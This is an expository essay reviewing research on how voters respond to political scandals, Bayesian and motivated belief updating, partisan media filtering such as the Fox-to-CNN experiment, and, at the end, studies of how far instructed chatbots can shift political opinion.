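Hamel and Miller left out members who resigned, members in their first term and anyone who lost a primary, the election in which a party chooses its candidate. This matters because many careers end before the general election. They cite Scott Basinger's finding that 73% of House members tainted by scandal survived the next primary, and 81% of those won the general election. Out of 100 such members, 27 would be gone before the general election, 14 would lose it and 59 would keep their seats. LegBranch's *Do members of Congress suffer the consequences of scandal?* puts the share who return at about two-thirds.

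About twice as many members therefore leave or are forced out before the general election as lose it. If parties have become quicker to push out the worst offenders, those who remain will have committed milder offenses, and the average penalty will shrink even if voters are as strict as ever. If the worst offenders now refuse to leave, the average penalty will understate how lenient voters have become. General election results alone are not enough to tell which of these changes has happened.

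The votes lost in the first election after a scandal may also understate its full effect. *The lingering effect of scandals in congressional elections* (2013) found that scandals reduced incumbents' margins beyond the first re-election. Turnout rose slightly in these elections, which suggests that some of the reduction came from people who would otherwise have stayed home rather than from supporters changing sides.

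Scandals after the first may do a politician little damage. Mandi Bates Bailey, who studied the question with Steven Nawara, told the Niskanen Center that several scandals hurt a candidate no more than one does. If that is right, a politician who already has a bad reputation can misbehave again without losing much more support. Hamel similarly argues that voters know Trump so well that they learn almost nothing from another accusation.

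### How an accusation becomes a scandal

Comparing the penalty for scandals across decades requires "scandal" to cover roughly the same conduct throughout. Nyhan (2015), in *Scandal Potential*, gives reason to doubt that it does. He dated the start of each presidential scandal to the first front-page Washington Post story that called a controversy about the president or executive branch a scandal, either in the headline or in the reporter's own words. He found 28 this way between 1977 and 2008, then examined what made a new scandal more likely to start in a given week.

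One factor was hostility toward the president among supporters of the opposing party. During one week in the autumn of 2003, when the Justice Department was investigating who had leaked the name of a CIA officer, Valerie Plame, only 16% of Democrats approved of George W. Bush. In Nyhan's model, the chance of a new scandal that week was 52%. If 80% of Democrats had approved of Bush, as they did after the September 11 attacks, the chance would have been 11%. Opposition politicians have more reason to pursue an allegation when their supporters dislike the president, and reporters can cover it more easily when leading politicians are already pressing it.

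The other factor was competing news. Its effect is harder to study because a big scandal itself fills the news, and a president in trouble may try to create a distraction. Nyhan therefore used events unrelated to a president's conduct, such as hurricanes, plane crashes, mass shootings and celebrity deaths. No new scandal began in any week with such an event. A controversy over government-backed loans to Iraq became a scandal in a quiet week of March 1992. The model gives a 10.5% chance of this happening that week, but the chance would have been 3.6% with a news story as big as the death of Princess Diana.

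These estimates come from only five presidencies, so the exact probabilities are uncertain. Evidence still matters in Nyhan's account. Some allegations are so well supported that they will become scandals in any week, and others are too weak ever to do so. Whether the many allegations in between become scandals depends on the context.

This makes trends hard to measure. Suppose voters always take 8 points off a politician's support for serious misconduct and 1 point for something trivial. In one decade the press reports eight serious scandals and two trivial ones, so the average penalty is 6.6 points. The next decade has the same mix, plus ten more trivial accusations that a more hostile opposition turns into scandals, and the average drops to 3.8. The average penalty has fallen by more than 40%, even though voters respond to each kind of misconduct exactly as they did before.

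Pew's figures show that approval of presidents among the opposing party has fallen to very low levels, so weak accusations have probably become more common. The bias is likely to be worst for presidents. Nyhan expects context to matter less for individual members of Congress, because discrediting one of them harms their party less. This makes Hamel and Miller's comparison somewhat more reliable than a similar one for presidents would be.

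There is also little sign that presidential scandals consistently lowered approval in the past. Nyhan cites a study by Brian Newman and Andrew Forcehimes that separately estimated how each event affected presidential approval. Only two scandals clearly lowered it. One was the Iran-Contra affair, in which Ronald Reagan's officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. The other involved Jimmy Carter's brother Billy and his dealings with Libya.

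### Surveys and real elections

Experiments avoid the problem of what counts as a scandal, because the researcher decides what voters learn, but their estimates of the penalty vary widely. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti 2020) pooled experiments that told people about corrupt politicians. The information lowered a candidate's vote share by about 32 percentage points in survey experiments, where participants say how they would vote in an imagined contest. It had no effect in field experiments, where researchers inform people before a real election and then measure how they vote.

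Incerti thinks both results are misleading. Surveys overstate how much voters punish corruption, because respondents give up nothing by condemning a corrupt candidate and may want to look upright to the interviewer. In a real election, voting against that candidate can mean accepting an opponent whose policies they hate. Field experiments understate the effect, because many people never read the leaflet, and those who do may forget it by election day.

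Dunning and colleagues pooled trials and estimated an effect near zero, with an interval from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 3.5. A two-point penalty would fit their results and could decide a close election. Prior knowledge alone can't explain the near-zero estimate, because people's earlier beliefs about their politicians had almost no correlation (0.053) with how those politicians had performed.

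Low expectations do matter for some voters, though. Arias, Larreguy and colleagues (2019) ran a field experiment in Mexico that told voters about mayors' misuse of public money. They argue that voters who already believed an incumbent guilty of malfeasance rarely punish him for it. Voters who assume that all mayors steal will learn little from proof that theirs did, and may even be relieved that he took less than they expected.

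Large public revelations seem to have more effect than private leaflets. Studies in Italy, Brazil and Mexico have found that media reports of politicians' misconduct reduced support for incumbents. The real penalty therefore lies between nothing and 32 points, and depends on how many people hear the news and how much it surprises them.

### Punishing undemocratic conduct

Most corruption experiments ask whether voters dislike misconduct. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, asked how much they would give up to punish it. They start from a simple model in which a voter scores each candidate:

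score = −a × (x − p)² − d × M

Here x is the voter's preferred policy and p is the candidate's, so the score falls as the two policies move apart. The number a is how much the voter cares about policy. M is 1 if the candidate has violated a democratic principle and 0 if not, and d is how much the voter cares about such violations. The voter chooses the candidate with the higher score.

When one of the two candidates behaves undemocratically, voters near the midpoint between them choose the other, while those further out stay with whoever is closer to them on policy. The band of voters who always choose the more democratic candidate is centered on the midpoint and has a width of d ÷ (a × the distance between the candidates), where d is the weight voters put on democracy and a is the weight they put on policy. With d = 2, a = 8 and candidates 0.4 apart, the band is 0.625 wide. If the candidates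 move to 0.8 apart, it shrinks to about 0.31. Voters care about democracy as much as before, but fewer of them act on it because switching candidates would now mean giving up more on policy.

Graham and Svolik tested this in 2018 on 1,691 Americans, who chose between pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate's party, policies and other traits. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party or telling the governor to ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

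These positions reduced a candidate's share of the vote by an average of 11.7 percentage points, from 50% to 38.3%. But many of the random pairings were unlike any real election. The penalty fell to 10.4 points in contests between a Democrat and a Republican, and to 7.3 when the two also had different platforms. When the Republican was to the right of the Democrat on both economic and social policy, as is normal, it was 3.5 points. The interval for that last estimate runs from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 9.5, so the experiment provides little information about the exact penalty in realistic contests.

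In an earlier round of the survey, the great majority of respondents had correctly rated these practices as undemocratic, so ignorance was not the main obstacle. Many still voted for the offending candidate, especially if he belonged to their party. Graham and Svolik estimate that people gave a violation by their own side only about half the weight they gave one by the other side. About 13% of those who would otherwise have backed their own party's candidate deserted him over a violation.

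Among the same respondents, candidates lost more support for private misconduct, whether several extramarital affairs or a conviction for underpaying taxes, than for any of the undemocratic positions. One reason may be that the positions were deliberately modest and neutrally worded. Supporting a redistricting plan that gains two seats is easier to excuse than canceling an election, and the experiment did not test positions that extreme.

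Graham and Svolik also found a real case in which they could compare voters who cast their ballots before and after a scandal. The day before Montana's special House election in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter who was asking him about healthcare. The state's three main newspapers withdrew their endorsements the next morning. Most absentee voters had already returned their ballots by then, so only people who voted on election day could take the assault into account.

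Graham and Svolik compared how absentee and election-day votes had shifted since November 2016 in 87 precincts. Election-day voters moved against Gianforte by 3.6 points relative to absentee voters. The estimates imply a loss of about 8 points in an evenly divided precinct, 2 points in one that was 70% Republican, and none above roughly 76%. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have shifted alike, which is hard to confirm. Because about 73% of ballots were absentee, the assault lowered his support by only about one point overall, in an election he won by six.

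A penalty of a few points matters only where elections are close. When a candidate loses 3.5 points to an opponent, the margin narrows by 7 points. Only about 5% of House districts had a margin that small in 2016, and about 15% did in 2018. In the other districts, the dominant party's candidate could lose that much support and still win.

### Partygate in Britain

British voters also weigh misconduct against party. In 2009, newspapers revealed that members of Parliament had abused their expenses. Andrew Eggers, whom Graham and Svolik cite, found that voters punished the members involved less severely where the contest between the parties mattered more. But a governing party's support fell rapidly after another British scandal.

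On November 30, 2021, the Daily Mirror reported that staff had held parties in Downing Street, the prime minister's residence and office, when the government's own pandemic rules forbade people to mix. A leaked video and an emailed invitation followed. Boris Johnson's Conservatives were roughly level with the opposition Labour Party in the polls at the end of November, but nearly ten points behind by mid-January 2022.

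Partygate, as the affair became known, was not the only cause. The Conservatives had already lost ground in early November, after the government tried to spare one of its members of Parliament a suspension for paid lobbying. A comparison that starts in October would attribute the effects of both scandals to Partygate. Energy prices were also rising. Still, few other events that winter could explain such a quick fall, and millions of people had made sacrifices to keep the rules, which made this breach unusually easy to judge.

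The gap narrowed after Russia invaded Ukraine in February and the war took over the news. In April the police fined Johnson for attending a gathering, and he refused to resign. In June, Conservative members of Parliament voted 211 to 148 to keep him as leader. He announced his resignation only in July, after dozens of ministers and aides had quit over a different matter, his handling of sexual misconduct allegations against a colleague he had promoted. A dataset of political survival could count Johnson as having survived Partygate, even though his party's support had dropped within seven weeks of the first report.

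## How people revise beliefs, and why their verdicts move less

Voters who stay loyal to a politician after a scandal may have disbelieved the accusation, or believed it and backed him anyway. Election results look the same in both cases. To distinguish the two, researchers run experiments in which they show evidence to some people and not others, then ask everyone what they believe about the facts and what they think of the politician or policy. In most of these experiments, people of all parties revise their beliefs in the direction of the evidence, but their verdicts, especially on politicians, change much less.

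### Two people and one report

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form it is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a belief of 80% has odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

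In the invented welfare-screening example, Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that the system makes many errors, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. The state auditor then publishes a critical report. Both think the auditor would publish one 60% of the time if the system were faulty and 20% of the time if it were sound, so the likelihood ratio is 3 and each person's odds triple. Ana's odds rise from 4 to 12, a probability of 92%. Ben's rise from 1/4 to 3/4, a probability of 43%. Both have moved toward the report's conclusion, but they still disagree because they started so far apart.

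Ben may trust the auditor less than Ana does. If he thinks the auditor is hostile and would have criticized even a sound system half the time, the ratio falls to 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2. If he suspects that the auditor mainly attacks systems that work, perhaps on behalf of a competitor, he would consider the report slightly more probable if the system were sound than if it were not.

| Reader | Belief before | Likelihood ratio | Belief after |
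|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who trusts the auditor | 80% | 3 | 92% |
| Ben, if he trusts the auditor | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Ben, if he thinks the auditor is hostile | 20% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Ben, if he thinks the auditor attacks sound systems | 20% | 0.8 | 17% |

When Ben thinks the auditor is hostile, the gap between him and Ana grows from 60 points to 69, even though both move in the same direction. In the last row, he moves away from the report's conclusion without making an arithmetic error.

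Someone can follow Bayes' rule and still not be sensible. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) imagines climate skeptics who think scientists would report warming 99% of the time if it were real and 98% of the time if it were not. A skeptic who starts out 1% sure that climate change is real will be 1.01% sure after reading the scientists' report.

### Why disagreement does not prove bias

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether partisans who keep disagreeing must be biased. Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, used panel surveys to argue that party loyalty pervasively biases how people see political events. He reasoned partly that people who interpret evidence the same way should gradually come to agree, and Democrats and Republicans had not.

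That inference depends on the version of Bayes' rule being used. The usual version in political science treats both a person's belief and the new evidence as uncertain estimates. Bullock (2007), in *Bayesian Updating of Political Beliefs*, shows that under this model people always become more certain as they learn, never move further apart, and eventually agree. None of this follows from Bayes' rule itself, and other models that obey it allow surprise, polarization and lasting disagreement. Even the usual model predicts agreement only if the thing people are learning about stays fixed, whereas a party's competence at running the economy, for example, can change from one government to the next. In a later article, Bullock concludes that disagreement among partisans is "never clear evidence of bias". Similarly, the philosophers Nielsen and Stewart prove in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization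 in a Bayesian Setting* that ideally rational people may never agree, even with unlimited shared evidence.

A better test looks at how far people move. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, use the usual model to show what bias would look like:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (evidence − old estimate)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when the person was unsure to begin with and when the evidence is precise. Suppose a Republican rates a Republican senator's corruption at 2, on a scale where zero is neutral and negative numbers mean honesty. An investigation then puts it at 6. If w is 0.5, her estimate rises to 4. If she distrusts the investigators and w is only 0.1, it rises to 2.4. A biased partisan trusts the investigators but reads bad news about her own side as milder than it is. If w is 0.5 but she reads the 6 as a 3, her estimate rises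 to 2.5, almost the same as the distrustful reader's.

The distrustful reader and the biased one respond differently only when the news is good. If the same investigators put the senator at −6, the biased partisan gives the finding full weight and drops to −2, while the distrustful one drops only to 1.2. Gerber and Green therefore define the unbiased case narrowly, as one in which people of different parties move equally far if they were equally uncertain beforehand and trusted the source equally before seeing its conclusion.

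Few studies measure all of those things. Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, tried to, using factual questions about politics. People revised their beliefs about 73% as far as Bayes' rule required, with a modest bias toward what they already believed and no polarization. People also revise too little outside politics, as psychologists found in the 1960s when they showed people colored balls drawn from one of two urns and asked which urn the balls came from.

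### The case for motivated reasoning

In the classic demonstration of motivated reasoning, published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same invented studies, some finding that executions deter murder and some finding the opposite. Each side found more fault with the research it disagreed with, even when the method was the same. Afterward both sides reported holding their original view more strongly.

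Charles Taber and Milton Lodge brought the idea into political science in 2006 with experiments on undergraduates. Students read four arguments for gun control and four against, and rated those on their own side as stronger. They also spent longer on the opposing arguments and put more effort into attacking them. In a separate task, they chose what to read from four sources, including the National Rifle Association and Citizens Against Handguns, and mostly picked the side they already favored. Their attitudes became more extreme over the session.

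But people can think poorly of unwelcome research without being biased. In another of Coppock's calculations, his imaginary skeptics believe that 5% of climate studies are good, that a good study would find climate change real only 1% of the time, and that a bad one would do so 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, they should give a study that finds climate change real about a 0.05% chance of being good, and one that finds it a hoax a 51% chance. Similarly, an employer who hears a dozen colleagues call a worker incompetent and a thirteenth praise him will doubt the thirteenth's judgment, even if she doesn't want the worker to be incompetent.

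Better evidence for motivation comes from studies in which people begin with similar beliefs but different interests. Gerber and Green describe a study by Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken in which women read research linking coffee to a breast disease. Coffee drinkers and non-drinkers started with roughly equal opinions about the link. Both groups became more convinced of it, but the non-drinkers changed their opinions more. In another death penalty experiment, people's prior attitudes stopped predicting their ratings of the research once they heard that a panel of experts would be used to check their accuracy. If they had only been applying their honest beliefs, the prospect of a check should have made little difference.

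Some partisan disagreement in surveys may reflect guesses rather than beliefs. People give more correct answers when researchers pay for them. In Northwestern IPR's *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters' Perception of the Facts?*, Bullock says that if surveys give people even slight encouragement to say "I don't know", "the partisan gap collapses". A president's supporter who knows nothing about unemployment may still guess whatever makes the president look good. Surveys that count such guesses as beliefs will exaggerate how stubborn the public is, because a new report can't correct an opinion that the person never held.

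### The search for backfire

Backfire, or backlash, is a more drastic effect in which evidence strengthens the belief it contradicts. An influential 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported it among conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. If backfire were common, publicizing a policy's failure would strengthen support for the policy, and public opinion would make errors harder to correct.

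The early evidence for polarization was weak. Lord, Ross and Lepper asked people to judge how their own views had changed, rather than measuring their attitudes before and after the reading. Later researchers who compared before-and-after answers mostly found no polarization, according to Gerber and Green, although one death penalty study did. Another of the few positive results came from 11 Christian believers and 8 nonbelievers who accepted a fake news story disproving the Resurrection. Taber and Lodge let students choose their reading, and the students chose arguments they agreed with, so the group would have polarized even if each student had moved toward whatever they read.

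Larger randomized experiments then failed to find the effect. Wood and Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found no backfire on any of them, even though they chose issues on which partisans seemed most likely to resist. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, also found none in three experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. Two of the experiments used online workers and one used a nationally representative sample. The death penalty experiment was a redesign of the 1979 study, this time with the research reports assigned at random and attitudes measured directly.

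These results are compatible with motivated reasoning. In Wood and Porter's experiments, liberals and conservatives consistently differed in how far they moved in response to the same correction. Andrew Little, a political scientist who builds models of motivated reasoning, argues that it should usually weaken the effect of evidence without reversing it. A voter who gives every unwelcome fact half the weight it deserves will never show a backfire effect, but he will correct his mistakes half as fast.

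### Parallel updating

Coppock argues that opposed groups move in the same direction by similar amounts after seeing the same persuasive information. This is a stronger claim than saying that backfire is absent. By persuasive information he means facts and arguments for or against a policy, excluding party cues, which are signals about what a party's supporters should think.

In one experiment, Coppock and two colleagues tested the effect of a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, in favor of a flat income tax. The participants were 860 online workers and 518 policy professionals, including congressional staff, journalists and lawyers. They read either the article or nothing, then rated a flat tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favor).

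| Sample | Effect on Republicans (standard error) | Effect on Democrats (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 1.13 (0.20) | 0.54 (0.15) |
| Policy professionals | 0.52 (0.25) | 0.29 (0.20) |

Every group moved toward a flat tax on average, though the estimate for Democratic professionals is too imprecise to exclude zero. Coppock (2021), in a later draft of the book, calls the party differences mild. Among the online workers, however, Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce, so "parallel" seems generous. Republicans already liked the idea more, by over a point, so the article widened the gap by more than half. The byline may have contributed to the difference, since the article identified Paul as a Republican. In *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), a discussion of the book by five political scientists, John Sides asked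 whether updating should still count as parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other.

Most of the effects are small. In the book, Coppock puts a typical one at about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, for an article, a video advertisement or a summary of research. His dissertation, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016), reported an average of 0.21 standard deviations across 20 experiments. After ten days, the average effect shrinks to between a third and a half of its original size, so a gain of 5 points becomes about 2. The flat-tax article's effect lasted better among online workers, with 80% remaining for Republicans and 58% for Democrats. Only one of the studies followed people for 30 days, and it found no further decline after the tenth day.

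The public can correct a mistake even if the parties update in parallel and never come to agree. Suppose 70% of one party and 40% of another support the screening program, and the parties are equally large. If support falls by 8 points in each, the gap stays at 30 points, but overall support drops from 55% to 47% and the program loses its majority.

Gerber and Green also found that presidential approval moved in parallel across parties, with a correlation of 0.77 between yearly changes among Democrats and Republicans from 1953 to 1988. They tested whether partisans responded less than independents when the news was bad for their own side, and found no clear sign of it. But they had only 29 yearly changes, so they could have missed a sizable bias. The margin of error for Democrats includes a response to bad news about 40% weaker than the response to good news. A later study by Lebo and Cassino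 did find that most partisans avoided blaming their own president for the economy.

Gerber and Green measured changes in approval in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) for their comparison with independents. This matters when a group's approval is close to 0% or 100%. Evidence that halves the odds of approval moves a group from 50% to 33%, and another from 8% to 4%. The two groups have responded equally in Bayesian terms, but a poll would show a drop of 17 points in the first and only 4 in the second. A modern president's opponents are roughly in the second group's position.

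### Facts and endorsements

*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments on Americans' attitudes to masks and vaccines between 2020 and 2022, with 85,191 respondents. The experiments compared information with endorsements on a subject that had become partisan.

In October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, researchers asked people how likely they would be to get one, and told some of them who had endorsed it. Donald Trump's endorsement lowered the share who said they were likely to get vaccinated by 9.2 percentage points on average, discouraging Democrats but encouraging strong Republicans. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, raised the share by 5.5 points, without a clear difference between the parties. When Trump and Fauci endorsed the vaccine together, the two effects roughly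 canceled out. In an April 2021 experiment, endorsements by Joe Biden and Barack Obama lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 9.7 and 10.9 points, respectively. That experiment covered only people who were still unvaccinated, who may have been unusually suspicious of anyone urging them to get the vaccine.

Facts and official guidance worked differently. In October 2022, warning people about a coming winter surge and telling them that vaccines and boosters gave the best protection raised intentions to get a booster by more than 8 points, with similar increases in both parties. In June 2021, telling people that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended masks only for the unvaccinated raised support for that policy by 6 points from a base of 24%. When the CDC went back to recommending masks for everyone, telling people about its recommendation raised support by only 1.5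 points. Some of the other information had no effect on anyone, and Baxter-King and colleagues also count that as a parallel response by the two parties.

The contrast between information and endorsements is less sharp than the title suggests. The CDC experiments added only the words "Following CDC recommendations" to one of the answers, which is closer to an endorsement than to a fact. The results fit a simpler rule, that people resist advice from politicians they dislike and accept some advice from sources they don't think of as political. The evidence that the parties moved equally is also limited, because in two of the five information experiments the researchers could not rule out a 10-point gap between them.

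Results from elsewhere suggest that trust in the endorser varies by country and audience. *Assessing WHO's influence* found that endorsements by the World Health Organization made people in Canada, Japan and the United States willing to get vaccinated sooner. In Kazakhstan, *Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent* found that endorsements of a measles vaccine by three different authorities had no effect in the full sample but made parents less willing to vaccinate. Parents spoke of government coercion during the pandemic. Distrust of the facts seldom pushes people in the wrong direction, but distrust of the source can, as it did with Ben in the last row of the first table.

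### From belief to verdict

The flat tax and the booster are policies, and information about a policy bears directly on whether to support it. Opinions of politicians are harder to change. In two experiments that Nyhan and colleagues ran in 2016, fact-checks of Trump's claims about crime and jobs corrected his supporters' beliefs without measurably changing their opinion of him. Bailard, Porter and Gross (2022) list later experiments with the same pattern, including some in which corrections of Trump's false statements as president made Republicans' beliefs more accurate but did not change their views of him or of the related policies.

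The pattern extends beyond Trump. Corrections of false claims about COVID-19 vaccines made people's beliefs more accurate but did not make them more willing to get vaccinated. A correction removes one bad reason for refusing, but a person may have others. The booster experiment seems to conflict with this result, but its message gave a reason to act to people who had already accepted the original vaccine. Bailard and colleagues also cite research by Emily Thorson showing that a false claim can keep affecting attitudes after people accept its correction.

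A simple model shows why verdicts might lag behind beliefs:

change in verdict = change in belief × importance × responsibility

Importance is the share of a voter's verdict that depends on the matter. Responsibility is how much of the matter the voter attributes to the politician. Suppose a fact-check moves a supporter's belief about crime by 20 points on a 100-point scale. If a candidate's accuracy about crime makes up 5% of her verdict, and she holds him fully responsible for what he said, her opinion of him falls by 1 point. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment would need about 28,000 people to detect that change reliably. We should therefore expect findings of "no measurable effect" even when voters are attentive, and such findings don't show what twenty corrections would do.

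Voters may also disagree about how much each fact matters. Gerber and Green imagine two studies, one showing that executions deter murder and the other that courts sometimes execute innocent people. Two readers could believe both studies completely and move in opposite directions on the death penalty, because one cares more about preventing murder and the other about preventing wrongful executions.

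People can adjust their views about who is responsible to suit their loyalties more easily than they can adjust their beliefs about the facts. The political scientist Martin Bisgaard showed this in four experiments in the United States and Denmark, published in 2019. When he gave people new information about the economy, partisans of both sides revised their beliefs to match it. But supporters of the governing party credited the government for good news and held it less responsible for bad news, while its opponents did the reverse. His earlier study of Britain found something similar during the financial crisis. As the economy collapsed, government supporters came to admit that it was in trouble but were reluctant to blame the government.

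In the model, blame-shifting cancels much of the effect of a large change in belief. Suppose a president's supporter comes to think the economy is 20 points worse, and the economy makes up half of her rating of him. That rating falls by 8 points if she holds him 80% responsible for the economy, but by only 2 if she decides he was 20% responsible. Either figure could be right for a particular recession, since presidents control only part of the economy. But people change the figure according to whose party is in power, which suggests motivated reasoning.

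This matters for judging AI deployment decisions because several organizations usually share responsibility for a harmful system. When the screening program cuts off 3,000 households, the governor's supporters can blame the agency that bought it, the company that built it, the contractor that installed it or the clerks who failed to check its results.

### Attention, rival messages and party cues

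The critics in *Conversation Among Critics* accepted that backfire is rare but doubted that parallel updating describes much of politics. Survey experiments require participants to read material that most people could ignore in ordinary life. Field experiments probably produce smaller effects, as Incerti found for corruption. Diana Mutz complained that most survey experiments don't check whether participants believed what they read.

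Outside experiments, people often hear replies to a message as well as the message itself. James Druckman said he had found that correcting people's misconceptions about the other party stopped working once they also received competing information. But some effects survive opposition. The crime statistics still had an effect when Trump's campaign chairman dismissed them. For his dissertation, Coppock randomly chose some people to put in a contentious frame of mind before showing them evidence about global warming, and their views still moved toward the evidence.

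The hardest objection to Coppock's argument concerns party cues. Eunji Kim pointed out that the argument leaves out cues about which group supports what, which most persuasive messages now contain. When Americans learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republicans usually become more favorable to it and Democrats less so. A cue can be useful to someone who trusts a party to share her values and lacks time to study the bill, but it can also overwhelm the facts. Sides noted that the parties have moved together on gay rights and marijuana but apart on many other issues. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* gives an example involving a question of fact. In the years after the invasion of Iraq, Democrats and Republicans may have drifted further apart over whether Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction, although the US government had announced that it did not.

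Diverging trends are compatible with Coppock's experiments. If Democrats and Republicans see different news, each group can respond normally to what it sees and still move away from the other. In that case, the problem is which facts reach people, and better reasoning would not fix it. According to Little, motivated reasoning might also stop partisans from converging. The experiments can't show how much different news and motivated reasoning each contribute, because they give everyone the same facts.

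Long scandals sometimes shift public opinion where leaflets fail. This may be because a story that stays in the news for weeks reaches more people and gives them new evidence before the effect of the old has faded. Suppose a single article moves its readers by 5 points, but only 30% of the public reads it. If half of those readers then see a rebuttal that cancels half the effect, and 40% of the remaining effect lasts ten days, the article has shifted public opinion by less than half a point at the end of that time.

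## Which facts reach people, and what AI changes

People can't revise a belief in response to news that never reaches them. Many people choose news outlets that share their politics, which researchers call selective exposure. When support for a politician barely moves after a scandal, supporters may have dismissed the news or never heard it.

Polls can't easily distinguish people who resist a fact from people who never heard it. Suppose that learning about the screening program's 3,000 wrongful cutoffs lowers support for it by 10 points among people of either party. If 60% of the governor's opponents hear the news but only 15% of supporters do, support falls by 6 points among opponents and by 1.5 among supporters. Supporters would seem more stubborn because their support fell only a quarter as much, even though people who heard the news responded equally in both groups.

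### A week of scandal headlines

In June 2017, a month after Donald Trump fired the FBI director, James Comey, a team led by the political communication researcher Joshua Darr tested how scandal news affects a president's supporters when it reaches them. The researchers paid 1,187 Americans to use a custom news site as their main news source for a week. Some saw the usual headlines, dominated that week by the investigation into Trump's ties to Russia. For others, they removed nearly all the Russia stories.

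Republicans who saw the stories rated Trump's job performance 7.6% lower than Republicans who didn't, as the team explained in Good Authority. Those who saw them also reported 10.9% less positive emotion toward him, such as pride or hope. Clicking on the stories made no difference, so the headlines seem to have been enough. Democrats' ratings didn't measurably change, probably because few of them approved of Trump to begin with.

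Participants could still hear about Russia elsewhere, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups, so the effect of hearing nothing at all may be larger. But they were online workers, who may not be typical Republicans, and the researchers expected the effect to fade quickly. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that Trump's supporters had stopped responding to news. His approval among Republicans may have held up that year partly because many of them saw little of this coverage.

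### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, ran a longer experiment with regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative cable channel, during the 2020 presidential campaign. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little of its more liberal rivals, CNN and MSNBC. The 763 participants watched about 14 hours of Fox in prime time each week. The researchers paid 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead and made no such offer to the other 459 (Yale Alumni Magazine, *Changing the channel*).

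The switch lasted from August 31 to September 25, 2020. To make sure people watched, the researchers quizzed them on the programs and paid only for correct answers. Picot reports in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview with the two researchers, that participants got 12.4 of 15 questions right on average. They watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week, or about 23 hours in all.

Fox had concentrated on racial protests and the supposed risk of fraud in postal voting, and CNN on COVID-19 and Trump's handling of it. Three days after the payments stopped, the people who had switched to CNN knew more of what it had reported. They were less likely to believe that Trump's campaign was taking serious precautions against the virus at its rallies, or that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent ballots. They were also more likely to agree that Fox would not report it if Trump did something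 wrong.

Most of these viewers were strong Trump supporters who disliked CNN, and Trump had spent years telling them not to trust it. They still learned from it, though they didn't come to like it any better.

Their opinions changed much less than their beliefs. Ratings of Trump fell by 3 points on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from cold to warm, and the researchers found no effect on how people voted. Views on policing, climate change and race hardly changed. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), which compares these results with a later field experiment, puts the drop in Trump's rating at about 0.07 standard deviations and the shift on issues in the news at about 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

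The changes did not last. Two months later, most participants had gone back to Fox and their opinions had returned to where they started (Lempinen 2022, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*). They may have forgotten what they learned, as people in Coppock's experiments partly did within ten days. Or Fox may have restored the old beliefs by giving viewers new reasons for them every night, which is Broockman and Kalla's explanation. To test which explanation is right, a study would have to keep some people away from both channels after the month ended.

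Broockman and Kalla blame what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a channel reports the facts that suit its side and leaves out the rest. CNN did this too, giving much less time than Fox to Trump's success in getting Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to normalize relations. The experiment therefore compares two partial accounts, and some of what people appeared to learn reflected CNN's emphasis. The researchers chose Fox viewers because a Republican was president and they could afford only one experiment. Nobody has run the reverse experiment with CNN viewers under a Democrat.

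Filtering on television can explain only part of the public's low responsiveness to evidence, because most people don't watch much partisan television. *Selective Exposure and Echo Chambers in Partisan Television Consumption* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025) found that about one American in seven watches more than eight hours of it a month. Among people who vote in Republican primaries, about one in four watches that much Fox. Few viewers who share a channel's politics also watch channels on the other side. Because primary voters choose the candidates, filtering what a quarter of them see can protect a politician from a challenge within the party, even if the wider public hears the facts those viewers miss.

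### How far a chatbot can move opinion

Chatbots could help people get around these filters, since anyone can ask about a story that their usual news sources don't cover. They could also add a new filter, because whoever controls a chatbot can instruct it to argue for one side. Researchers have mostly studied the second possibility.

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models, the systems behind chatbots. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 15 points among those who had disagreed at the start. The typical article or advertisement in Coppock's research moved people by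 about 5 points. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and 36% to 42% of its effect remained a month later.

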